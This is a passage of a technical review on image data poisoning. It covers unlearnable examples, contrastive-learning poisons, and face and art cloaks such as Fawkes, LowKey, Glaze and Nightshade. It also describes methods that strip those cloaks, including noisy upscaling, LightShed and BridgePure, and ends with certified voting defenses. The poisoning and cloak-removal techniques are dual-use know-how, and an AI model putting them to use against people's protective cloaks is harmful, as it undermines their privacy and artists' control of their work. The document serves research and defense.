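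Neither optimizing noise through augmentations nor choosing a robust signal is clearly better. In tests by Wang and colleagues, SEM, which is optimized through crops, flips and random noise, held accuracy under adversarial training to 32.43%, compared with 81.19% for synthetic linearly separable noise. But DUNE, which relies on its choice of signals, did better still at 24.96% and far outperformed SEM under JPEG compression. At JPEG quality 50, accuracy with FUSE was half that with PIL, despite the added filter. The range of changes the noise can survive seems to matter more than how it was made to survive them. SEM's optimization left out compression, and PIL's linear signal turned out to be vulnerable to it.

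In the latest CIFAR-10 tests, the poisons published in 2026 generally held trainers to lower accuracy than earlier ones did. Trainers could recover about 80% accuracy on nearly every earlier poison by compressing the images. The highest accuracy reported is 67.97% for DUNE and 54.56% for FUSE. PIL is the exception among the 2026 poisons, since strong compression and adversarial training each undo most of its effect.

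That lead depends heavily on which augmentations the researchers tested. The FUSE paper reports no tests with grayscale or UEraser. DUNE was tested against UEraser, but with the short training schedule that may also have made SEP look strong. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, UEraser raised accuracy on DUNE from 6.78% to 49.22%, about the same as the 49.80% to 53.40% it gave on four older poisons. Published results for GAA, the newest augmentation method, cover only poisons from 2023 or earlier.

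A trainer who has some clean, labeled images can try several treatments and keep the one that works best. The highest accuracy in each row is therefore a better measure of a poison than its average. SEP looks almost perfect under grayscale but almost useless under JPEG, so a trainer would choose JPEG. For DUNE and FUSE, the highest reported accuracies are only lower limits on what a trainer could achieve, because nobody has reported trying the most obvious remaining treatments, such as a full-length UEraser run.

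## Poisons for contrastive learning, where augmentation is the training signal

The unlearnable examples in the last two sections target supervised training, in which the network learns from labels and augmentation is optional. Contrastive learning trains an image network without labels and depends on augmentation much heavier than crops and flips. A trainer who finds that supervised training fails on protected images can switch to contrastive learning, so a data owner has to plan for the heavier augmentation too.

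### The contrastive loss

SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, makes two randomly augmented copies of each image, called views. The usual augmentation crops out a random part of the image and stretches it to full size, sometimes mirrors it, changes its brightness, contrast and colors, and sometimes converts it to grayscale. The network converts each view into a list of numbers, its features. Training pulls the features of two views of one image together and pushes those of different images apart.

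A batch of $B$ images gives $2B$ views. If views $i$ and $j$ come from the same image, and $z_i$ stands for the features of view $i$, the loss for that pair is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(z_i,z_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(s(z_i,z_k)/\tau\big)} .$$

Here $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in $s$. The training program averages this loss, called InfoNCE, over all pairs.

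In a batch of two images with $\tau=0.5$, the loss is $\log(1+2e^{-2})\approx 0.24$ if a view's features point the same way as its partner's and at right angles to those of the other two views. If the network gives all four views the same features, the loss is $\log 3\approx 1.10$, so the network has to tell images apart as well as match views. Without augmentation, the two views of an image would be identical and match automatically, leaving the network much less to learn.

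After training, the trainer freezes the network and fits a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to its features using labeled images. The accuracies below are those of the linear probe.

MoCo computes the features of one view with a momentum encoder, a second network whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first network's. BYOL also uses a momentum encoder, but it only pulls views of the same image together and doesn't push different images apart. SimSiam also trains only by pulling views together, but it has no momentum encoder.

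Most poisons designed for supervised training barely affect contrastive learning. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, found that error-minimizing noise lowered supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 14.7%, but contrastive accuracy by only 0.2 points. He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, attribute such failures to the noise being a cue to a label, which contrastive training never uses. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, attribute them instead to augmentation, since contrastive training teaches a network to ignore whatever augmentation distorts.

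### Optimizing the noise through both views

He and colleagues introduced contrastive poisoning, which replaces the supervised loss in error-minimizing noise with the contrastive one. With the two random augmentations $t$ and $t'$ written out, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,t'}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\,\{t(x_i+\delta_i),\;t'(x_i+\delta_i)\}\big).$$

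The noise works if it makes the two views easy to match, so that the network learns little from the picture itself. To do this, the noise must remain recognizable after two different sets of random augmentations.

The program trains a surrogate feature extractor on 100 batches, then updates the noise on 100 batches with five small steps each, and repeats this 600 times. The gradient reaches each pixel through both views:

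$$\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}=J_t^{\top}\,\nabla_{v}\mathcal{L}+J_{t'}^{\top}\,\nabla_{v'}\mathcal{L},$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are the views and $J_t$ records how each pixel of a view depends on each pixel of the image. If one view is 20% brighter, for example, its gradient is multiplied by 1.2 on the way back. A pixel that one crop cuts off still receives a gradient if the other view includes it. The paper shows that all the standard contrastive augmentations are differentiable and argues that ignoring them can make a poison useless, but it doesn't test a poison crafted without them.

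MoCo and BYOL normally block gradients through the momentum encoder because they update it by averaging instead. If the poisoner also blocks these gradients, the noise isn't optimized to influence the momentum encoder's output. Letting gradients through both networks instead lowered the victim's accuracy from 74.8% to 55.1% with MoCo, and from 79.9% to 59.6% with BYOL. It lowered accuracy in all twelve combinations of poison and victim tested, by 6.5 to 20.3 points.

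In the table, the noise is bounded by 8/255 and the attacker uses the same contrastive method as the victim. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and method | Clean data | Separate noise per image | Shared noise per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 91.8% | 44.9% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo | 91.8% | 55.1% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 92.2% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 63.6% | 19.9% | 34.7% |
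| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 69.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% |

Contrastive poisoning lowers accuracy a lot, but still leaves it well above the 10% to 20% that supervised poisons often reach on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because noise that survives both sets of changes is harder to find within the same bound.

Feature measurements support the idea that the noise lets the network match views without learning the image content. After training on poisoned images, the network gave two views of a poisoned image almost identical features, while the features of two views of a clean image could be as far apart as orthogonal vectors. The damage also carried over to other tasks. A linear probe trained and tested on clean CIFAR-100 scored 16.7% using a network trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, compared with 47.2% using one trained on clean images.

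The owner has to guess which method the trainer will use, much as earlier poisoners had to guess the augmentation. When separate noise was computed with SimCLR, models trained with MoCo still reached 82.0% accuracy, and those trained with BYOL reached 85.4%. Shared noise computed with BYOL kept accuracy between 57% and 62% with all three methods, but making it requires labels.

When the owner protected 80% of CIFAR-10 with separate noise, SimCLR reached 72.2% accuracy when trained on the whole dataset and 78.6% when trained on only the clean 20%, so including the protected images made the network worse. With robust error-minimizing noise, adding protected images to clean ones had made little difference or had helped the trainer.

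### Stronger augmentation in supervised crafting

Contrastive poisoning is slow to compute, and its separate noise hardly affects supervised training. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) looked for one poison that would harm both supervised and contrastive training. They kept the supervised crafting methods but replaced the usual mild crops and flips with contrastive augmentation. Augmented unlearnable examples (AUE) apply this change to error-minimizing noise, and augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP) applies it to the adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues.

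The method relies on a link between the two kinds of training. A supervised network trained with heavy augmentation has to give the right label to every view of an image, so two views of one image must produce similar outputs. Wang and colleagues make this precise for a simplified model with $n$ classes, in which a linear layer with weights $W$ turns features into class scores. If the average squared error per class is $E$, then with probability at least $1-2\sqrt{E}$ the scores of both views lie within $\sqrt{n\sqrt{E}}$ of the correct answer, and therefore within twice that distance of each other. If $W$ stretches every vector by at least a factor $\sigma>0$, the features must satisfy

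$$\|z_i-z_j\|\le\frac{2\sqrt{n\sqrt{E}}}{\sigma}.$$

A small supervised loss thus pulls the two views together, as contrastive training does. The argument requires the number of features to equal the number of classes. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 features and only ten classes on CIFAR-10, so two views could get the same scores from different features. In an experiment with a ResNet-18, the contrastive loss still fell during supervised training with contrastive augmentation.

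A setting between 0 and 1 controls the strength of augmentation during crafting. With AUE on CIFAR-10, SimCLR's accuracy was 83.5% at strength 0, 64.1% at 0.2, 56.7% at 0.4 and 52.4% at 0.6. Ordinary error-minimizing noise therefore seems to fail against contrastive learning mostly because of the augmentation. The absence of labels in contrastive learning can't be the main reason, because the crafting loss used labels at every strength.

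Stronger augmentation during crafting isn't always better. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used a strength of 0.6 for AUE and 0.4 for AAP, below the trainer's standard strength of 1, because very strong augmentation made the noise harder to optimize. They also turned on one type of augmentation at a time. The table gives SimCLR's accuracy.

| Changes used in crafting | AUE | Targeted AAP |
|---|---|---|
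| none of the three | 83.5% | 52.3% |
| resized crops only | 88.7% | 44.9% |
| color changes only | 79.4% | 52.9% |
| grayscale only | 58.7% | 52.0% |
| all three | 52.4% | 39.1% |

Accounting for grayscale when crafting the poison produces most of AUE's improvement but does not improve AAP on its own. This fits the supervised tests, where converting images to grayscale removed most of the effect of error-minimizing noise but left targeted adversarial poisons effective. Each poison gained most from being crafted to withstand a change that would otherwise have weakened it.

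The next table compares the finished poisons on CIFAR-10.

| Poison | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.5% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 92.3% |
| Contrastive poisoning, made with SimCLR | 94.5% | 38.7% | 69.3% | 79.5% |
| Targeted adversarial poisons | 9.5% | 48.4% | 53.8% | 53.0% |
| AUE | 18.9% | 52.4% | 57.0% | 58.2% |
| Targeted AAP | 9.2% | 39.1% | 40.4% | 43.3% |

Targeted AAP limited the trainer to at most 43.3% accuracy with any of these methods, while a trainer facing contrastive poisoning could avoid its effect by using supervised training. AUE took 2.7 hours to compute on one graphics processor and AAP took 2.2 hours, compared with 48 hours for contrastive poisoning. On ImageNet-100, AUE limited every method to at most 7.5% accuracy.

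These figures depend on how the trainer fits the linear probe. Wang and colleagues fitted it on poisoned images, and He and colleagues used clean ones. This probably explains much of their disagreement over the older targeted adversarial poisons, which left SimCLR with 48.4% accuracy in one paper and 81.5% in the other. Wang and colleagues found that a clean probe weakens AUE and AAP but not contrastive poisoning, so the network still learns useful features from AUE and AAP data. They argue that a trainer wouldn't have clean images, but even a small set of clean, labeled images might be enough to fit a linear classifier.

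AUE's results are also less reliable than AAP's. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) retested both. SimCLR trained on AUE-protected CIFAR-100 images reached 61.11% accuracy, compared with 13.6% in the original report and 63.52% on clean data. For targeted AAP, the retest gave 18.31%, close to the original 20.1%.

Liu and colleagues' poison, a rival to AAP, alternates between supervised and contrastive updates to the same noise. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, the most successful of six training methods reached 41.72% accuracy on their poison and 48.61% on targeted AAP. Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with 61.8% for Liu's method and 43.3% for AAP. Each team found its own poison stronger, so neither ranking is reliable.

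### When the trainer adds something else

Neither He and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the trainer's standard contrastive augmentation, so it is unknown how well these poisons would survive tighter crops or larger color changes. Both teams did test additional treatments, and the table shows SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first column of results comes from He and colleagues and the other two from Wang and colleagues, who used a smaller cutout and a different form of adversarial training.

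| Trainer adds | Contrastive poisoning | AUE | Targeted AAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 44.9% | 52.4% | 39.1% |
| cutout | 47.7% | 51.8% | 37.9% |
| weak random noise | 54.1% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| slight blur (3×3 pixels) | 47.8% | 69.1% | 76.7% |
| adversarial training | 79.3% | 80.9% | 78.4% |

Cutout made almost no difference, perhaps because the poisons already had to survive random crops. Slight blur nearly doubled accuracy on AAP. The augmentations used in crafting did not include blur, and crafting noise to survive grayscale pushes it towards fine patterns, which blur removes. Blur is a standard part of contrastive recipes for larger images, but the recipe in the ImageNet-100 tests apparently left it out. AUE's very low accuracies there may therefore overstate how well it works against a typical trainer.

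He and colleagues write that adversarial training can't defend against contrastive poisoning, but in their test it raised accuracy from 44.9% to 79.3%. Their new augmentation deletes a quarter of the pixels at random and fills the gaps with matrix completion, which estimates missing values from the broad structure of the rest of the image. It did better than adversarial training, with 85.6% accuracy on separate noise and 88.2% on shared noise, close to the 91.8% for clean data. However, the owner hadn't crafted the poison to survive this augmentation, and could include random pixel deletion in the crafting as easily as random crops.

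### Later poisons

Huang and colleagues made a poison that harms contrastive learners without simulating augmentation. Their method applies CUDA's class-specific blur, then fits a second filter that undoes most of it, leaving a sharper image with a faint class-specific pattern. The filter acts on the whole image, so any crop still contains its effect. SimCLR trained on the poisoned images reached 43.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9.30% on ImageNet-100, compared with 66.58% and 26.12% for CUDA. The paper gives no pixel bound for the filtered images, so these results can't be fairly compared with those for noise limited to 8/255.

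The same tests cast doubt on the strength of contrastive poisoning. SimCLR reached 73.08% on CIFAR-10 images protected with separate noise, far above the original result of 44.9%. Huang and colleagues trained for 400 epochs instead of 1,000, but they don't explain the gap. They didn't test AUE or AAP.

Attackers can also plant backdoors in contrastive learners by poisoning their training data. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) introduces an attack that aligns noisy images carrying the trigger with reference images and reports that common defenses have trouble stopping it.

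## Image cloaks for faces and art: what happens when the trainer moves last

People run protective cloaks on their own photographs or paintings before posting them. A cloak adds a faint perturbation so that a model trained on the picture learns something false about the person's face or the artist's style. As with unlearnable examples, the poisoner is the picture's owner and the victim is whoever scrapes it. The tools are public, so a trainer who wants to defeat a cloak can download it too.

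### Cloaks built to survive processing

Face-recognition services usually convert every photo into a list of features and match a new photo to the stored photo with the closest features, rather than training a new network for each person. Fawkes, released in July 2020, perturbs a person's photos so that their features are far from those of the real face. A security-camera picture of that person should then match somebody else. The article *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies* reports that Fawkes was 100% effective in a small test with 50 images.

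Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, found Fawkes much weaker against commercial services and built a tool that plans for more of the recognition process. For a photo $x$, LowKey searches for an altered photo $x'$ that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[d_i(x')+d_i\big(G(x')\big)\Big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x').$$

Here $d_i(u)$ measures how far network $i$ places the features of $u$ from those of the original, after a program has found, cropped and aligned the face. $G$ is a Gaussian blur, and the last term penalizes visible changes. LowKey averages over four networks. It computes gradients through the resizing and the blur, as Witches' Brew does through its crops, but the blur is fixed rather than random.

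The team cloaked the stored photos of 100 celebrities and tested whether two services could identify the celebrities in new pictures. The table shows the share the services recognized.

| Service and test | No cloak | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

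JPEG compression raised the rate at which Amazon had the right person among its top 50 matches, but only to 3.8% for photos protected by LowKey. When the photos were blurred first, eight other recognition networks recognized at most 1% of the people protected by LowKey, and 13% to 23% of those protected by a version without the blur term. This blur was slightly weaker than the one LowKey was designed to withstand. Large photos were harder to protect, and even at the strongest setting Amazon's top-50 rate was 32.5%. Cherepanova and colleagues warn that specially engineered systems may get around the tool.

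Other cloaks target image generators. A forger can fine-tune a generator such as Stable Diffusion on a few pictures, then use it to imitate an artist's style or produce fake photos of a person. Glaze alters a painting so that a generator's encoding of it moves towards a different style. Nightshade alters a picture so that its encoding doesn't match its caption, and a model trained on many such pictures learns the wrong concept. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025), people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times.

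*Glaze* (2023) reports that forgers could mimic an artist's style in 6% of cases from cloaked art, compared with 96% from uncloaked art. It also reports that the cloak survives pixel smoothing. It acknowledges that forgers can still use older, uncloaked works and that making a cloak future-proof is difficult.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *MetaCloak*, used expectation over transformation (EOT) to protect photos of faces. In simplified form, their tool solves

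$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 11/255}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}\big(t(x+\delta),\theta\big).$$

The loss measures how badly a generator with weights $\theta$ reconstructs the photo from a noisy copy. The tool draws $\theta$ from a pool of five surrogates, each at a different stage of fine-tuning, and briefly trains the chosen surrogate on the cloaked photos before updating the cloak. The transformations $t$ are those the trainer might apply.

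In the main test, the trainer blurred, cropped and resized the photos and mirrored half of them before fine-tuning. The table shows a face detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the generated pictures contained a face.

| Version of the cloak | Detector's confidence |
|---|---|
| no cloak | 0.903 |
| neither EOT nor surrogate pool | 0.879 |
| surrogate pool only | 0.787 |
| EOT only | 0.515 |
| both | 0.432 |

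The cloak did little without expectation over transformation (EOT), which accounted for most of the improvement. The tool also worked on Replicate, an online fine-tuning service, where it cut the score from 98.9% to 21.8%. But when the trainer added super-resolution, which sharpens and enlarges a picture, confidence rose from 0.432 to 0.824.

### Why the order of moves matters

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argue that no cloak can protect people in the long run. They describe a game in which, each round, people post new photos using the best cloak available, and the trainer adds these photos to everything collected earlier. Nobody can change a photo once a trainer has scraped it, so a trainer who later finds a method that defeats an old cloak can use the photos it protected and ignore all the newer ones.

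Better cloaks don't restore the lost protection, because faces change slowly and a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognize them at 30. A cloak is fixed once the photo is posted, but it has to work against every future model. The person who posted the photo usually can't test the trainer's private model, so they don't find out whether the cloak worked.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two ways for a trainer to exploit this, using over 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, one person cloaked all their stored photos. An ordinary network misidentified these people 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the cloak, compared with 8% for people whose photos weren't cloaked.

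In one strategy, the researchers ran Fawkes and LowKey on photos of up to 265 people and fine-tuned the network to recognize both the clean and cloaked versions, in effect using the cloaks as an augmentation. The new network identified other people who used cloaks as reliably as it identified everyone else. Training this way is easier than adversarial training, because a published cloak doesn't change in response to the network. The researchers also trained a detector on photos of 25 people. On photos of 20 new people, it caught 99.8% of the cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked.

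The trainer's other strategy was to wait for a better model. The original Fawkes substantially raised errors only on the network it had been tuned to fool. Fawkes 1.0, released in April 2021, fooled several established networks but not MagFace (March 2021) or a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's CLIP (January 2021). LowKey fooled MagFace, but the fine-tuned CLIP misidentified LowKey users only 16% of the time.

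These results are weaker evidence that waiting helps the trainer than they first appear. MagFace and CLIP came out before Fawkes 1.0, and the original Fawkes failed on older networks too. Much of the failure occurred when cloaks made with one network were tested on another of about the same age.

In a separate experiment, the researchers perturbed ImageNet test images to fool four networks available in 2015. A network from December 2015 had the right label among its top five guesses for 36% of these images, and one from October 2020 did so for 86%. Progress was uneven, though, and the images were test inputs, not poisons.

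Switching to a newer cloak didn't help people who had used an old one. Version 1.0 of the Fawkes cloak normally fooled one network every time, but when half of a person's photos carried the original cloak and half carried version 1.0, that network's error rate was only 6%. A single uncloaked photo could also greatly weaken the protection. A trainer could also use only photos posted before the first cloaks existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against such uses of face recognition, and warn that cloaks may encourage cautious people to post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

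### Simple processing and the tool makers' replies

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against tools a forger could easily download. Mist works much like Glaze, and Anti-DreamBooth makes it harder for a generator to learn from a person's photos.

Their most effective method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to the cloaked picture and then runs an upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures and restores detail. Glaze's designers had already tested JPEG compression followed by upscaling and claimed that the cloak survived it. The upscaler magnifies the damage left by JPEG, but it handles added noise well because its training included noisy pictures. Replacing the compression with noise was therefore enough to make the method work.

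For each of ten artists, paid reviewers compared forgeries made from cloaked art with forgeries made from uncloaked art. The score is how often they preferred the forgery made from cloaked art, so 50% means the cloak gave no protection. Noisy upscaling reached a median score above 40% against all three tools. Forgeries from Glaze-protected art scored 30% even when the forger used a standard fine-tuning program and did nothing to remove the cloak. Hönig and colleagues had calculated from figures published by Glaze's designers that this score should be at most 10%.

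Protection varied between artists, and the tools gave them no way to check how well their own work was protected. The reviewers weren't artists, because most artists Hönig and colleagues contacted were reluctant to take part. The team argues that ordinary viewers' opinions still matter, since those viewers are potential buyers.

In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), Glaze's designers objected that the evaluation of IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, relied on automated scores and that the method worked poorly for contemporary artists, whose work the generator hadn't already learned. The later study used human reviewers and found similar scores for noisy upscaling on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

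Hönig and colleagues told the tool makers about their results before publishing. Glaze 2.0 also failed their tests, and its designers then released version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks in the study. The update can't protect art already published with an older version. *GLEAN* (2024) soon reported promising results from a removal model trained on version 2.1.

### Learning to remove a cloak

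When a cloaking tool is public, a trainer can cloak as many pictures as they like and use them to train a model that removes the cloak. In *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), the model learns the perturbation's pattern, detects it in new pictures and removes it. It identified 99.98% of pictures cloaked with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on clean ones. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed detects cloaks by suppressing the picture's content and amplifying structured patterns in the perturbation. A single LightShed model can recognize several kinds of cloak.

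*BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on pairs of pictures, one clean and one protected. The model learns a gradual, noisy path from the clean picture to the protected one, then follows it backwards for pictures available only in protected form. The trainer needs some clean pictures of a similar kind and access to the protection tool, but doesn't need to know how the tool works.

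The method also removes unlearnable noise. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on protected data. Clean training data gives 94.01%.

| Poison | No treatment | Adversarial training | BridgePure, 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 23.79% | 83.86% | 93.64% | 93.73% | 93.87% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 20.96% | 85.47% | 84.34% | 92.69% | 93.50% |
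| Targeted adversarial poisons | 9.51% | 81.82% | 86.81% | 87.62% | 92.91% |

Robust error-minimizing noise was harder to remove than the plain version, but only until the trainer had about 1,000 pairs. The figures come from the best of four settings, so a trainer who couldn't compare results on clean images might do slightly worse.

Five or ten paintings by the same artist were enough to remove the visible effects of Glaze 2.1 and Mist from the forgeries. The test covered one artist, and its evidence is mainly sample pictures.

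Two papers from 2026 also suggest that the trainer has the advantage. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* notes that a trainer can build a removal model from public, uncloaked pictures without knowing which cloak to expect. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* found that just shrinking the picture defeats most portrait cloaks, though it lowers the resolution.

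Cloak designers have improved their tools as well. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (November 2026) introduces a cloak trained to survive purification, which tries to remove cloaks from pictures. The paper measures how closely generated faces resemble the real person, so lower scores mean better protection. Uncloaked photos scored 0.406. The new cloak scored 0.070, or 0.123 after JPEG compression. PhotoGuard, an older cloak, lost all its protection after compression, going from 0.172 to 0.408. MetaCloak barely changed, from 0.321 to 0.338, but it gave little protection to begin with. Regenerating the picture with a large image model still removed most of every cloak's protection.

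### Pretrained networks

Most tests of unlearnable examples train a network from random weights, but many trainers start from a pretrained network, which already recognizes a wide range of objects. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that this defeats much of the protection. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on protected ones.

| Poison | Random starting weights | Pretrained on ImageNet |
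|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Synthetic linearly separable noise | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

The pretrained network reached only 84.10% accuracy on clean data, about ten points below ordinary training from scratch, so a better fine-tuning recipe might change these figures. Li and colleagues also replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and the protection became stronger as they replaced more. This is probably because a network that can already recognize a dog relies less on noise to predict the label.

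BAIT is a poison that works against this prior knowledge. A surrogate learns to label protected pictures correctly. The optimization then puts the noise for one class on pictures from another and adjusts it until the surrogate predicts the noise's class. For example, "cat" noise on a picture of a dog has to make the surrogate predict "cat". Using a pretrained surrogate alone wasn't enough, since error-minimizing noise made that way still left the victim model with 59.84% accuracy.

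BAIT held accuracy to 21.08% under mixup and 17.12% under JPEG compression at quality 50, but accuracy rose to 68.08% at quality 10. The trainer can still choose a newer pretrained network after the owner publishes the images. Li and colleagues found that vision transformers resisted the poisons better than older designs, but BAIT remained the strongest poison they tested.

### When the poisoner is hidden

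Someone who secretly poisons a public dataset also commits first. Once the victim has downloaded the images, the attacker can't revise them, and the victim can choose any architecture or augmentation. But the victim has much less information than a company that wants to defeat Fawkes.

| Poison | What the poisoner has to guess | What the trainer can learn beforehand | How the trainer would notice that it works |
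|---|---|---|---|
| Face and art cloaks | all later models and removal methods | how the public tool changes pictures | errors on clean photos, or poor forgeries |
| Unlearnable examples | augmentation, adversarial training, pretrained network | often the published method | low accuracy on clean images |
| Contrastive poisons | contrastive method, or a switch to supervised training | often the published method | low accuracy of the linear probe |
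| Targeted poisons | architecture, augmentation, how many poisons the victim collects | little about the target, or whether an attack exists | an error on the target, if anyone checks it |
| Hidden-trigger backdoors | the same, plus how the trigger will look in use | little about the trigger or the classes | errors when the trigger appears |

Moving last helps a trainer who can test different responses and see which works. The victim of a targeted poison lacks that feedback. On CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew changed clean accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point, so the victim can't use clean accuracy to tell whether a model is still poisoned. The victim could go back to older data, as the face-recognition trainer can, but wouldn't know which date was safe.

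A backdoor attacker also acts after the victim has finished training, by adding the trigger. The attacker in the Checkerboard tests could double the trigger's strength at that stage to overcome blurring. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that the advantage shifts to the attacker in attacks on finished models, where the model's owner commits first and the attacker adapts.

The victim therefore needs defenses that don't depend on recognizing the attack. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) gives differentially private training as a partial example, though such training greatly reduced accuracy in the tests of Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent.

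Keeping the augmentation secret can help when the likely recipes require different perturbations. In *Data Taggants*, guessing the wrong recipe removed most of the poison's effect, whether the guessed augmentation was too heavy or too light. A victim could therefore choose a recipe at random after collecting the data. But the dataset owners there planned for one recipe at a time, and an attacker who averaged over both recipes might do better.

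Keeping the augmentation secret helps little if the victim uses the crops and flips that everyone expects, or if one poison survives all the likely options. Secrecy is also hard to maintain because researchers often publish their training code. Choosing augmentations at random from a known list is more dependable. In the four-pixel example, the attacker knew that half of the images would shift, and the poison still lost three quarters of its original effect.

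Even after training, a victim may be able to remove the effect of a poison that depended on the old augmentation by retraining with a very different one. If the old and new models disagree about an image, that could be a sign of a targeted attack, but the victim would have to test the targeted image, and unpoisoned models also disagree sometimes.

Secrecy could help the makers of cloaks as well, but keeping the code private isn't enough. Glaze has no public source code, but anyone can run it and collect its output. Wang and colleagues suggest that protection services check who owns a picture before cloaking it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider giving each user a secret random variation, so that a trainer couldn't learn to handle one person's cloak by studying another's. They call designing such a cloak an open problem, and the cloak would still be vulnerable to a trainer who waits for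 a better model.

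## What certified defenses guarantee against the same attacks

Certified defenses can protect a victim who doesn't recognize the attack, because their proofs cover every attack within a stated limit. The two main ways to get such proofs for poisoning are to train many networks and have them vote, or to randomize training so heavily that no single example has much influence.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

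*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate network on each part and lets the networks vote on every test image. A fixed rule assigns each training image to a part using only the image itself, so a poison can't push other images into different parts. In the experiments, the rule uses the remainder when the sum of the image's pixel values is divided by $k$. Inserting or removing one training image changes one part and therefore at most one vote.

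Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The prediction can't change as long as the attacker makes no more than

$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions and removals. The last term is 1 if class $c'$ comes before $c$ in the list of classes, because the earlier class wins a tie.

Suppose nine networks vote on a picture, with six votes for "dog", two for "cat" and one for "frog". An inserted poison can at worst turn one dog vote into a cat vote, making it 5–3, and a second can make it 4–4. Ties go to the class listed first, so the prediction is certified against two poisons if "dog" is listed before "cat", and against only one otherwise.

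Altering an image counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may add the new version to another. A 1% budget on CIFAR-10 allows 500 poisons, which therefore count as 1,000 changes.

The proof holds however much the poisons are perturbed, even if their labels are wrong. It also holds whether or not a poison survives augmentation. Levine and Feizi trained their CIFAR-10 networks with augmentation but fixed the random seed, because the proof requires each network to depend only on its own part of the data. Even an attacker who knew every crop in advance could change at most one network's vote with each inserted poison.

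The certificate extends to backdoors if the user applies it to the image with the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger wouldn't fool networks trained without poisoning.

### Certified poison counts on CIFAR-10

Splitting the training data into more parts gives the attacker more votes to overturn, but each network learns from fewer images. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, obtained a stronger guarantee from the same data by letting each image help train $d$ networks, out of $kd$ in total. A poison still reaches the same share of the networks, $1/k$, but some of them may already vote for the attacker's label, and the poison can't gain those votes. If a poison reaches four networks, of which three vote "dog"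 and one already votes "cat", it can switch at most three votes. Each switch reduces the dog's lead over the cat by two, so the lead falls by at most six votes instead of eight.

The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each defense classified correctly and certified against a given number of altered training images.

| Defense | Networks | Accuracy, no attack | 5 altered | 10 altered | 25 altered | 500 altered |
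|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts, k = 50 | 50 | 70.15% | 46.44% | 19.36% | 0% | 0% |
| Finite Aggregation, k = 50 | 1,600 | 70.44% | 50.31% | 19.93% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate parts, k = 250 | 250 | 55.84% | 44.31% | 34.01% | 13.55% | 0% |
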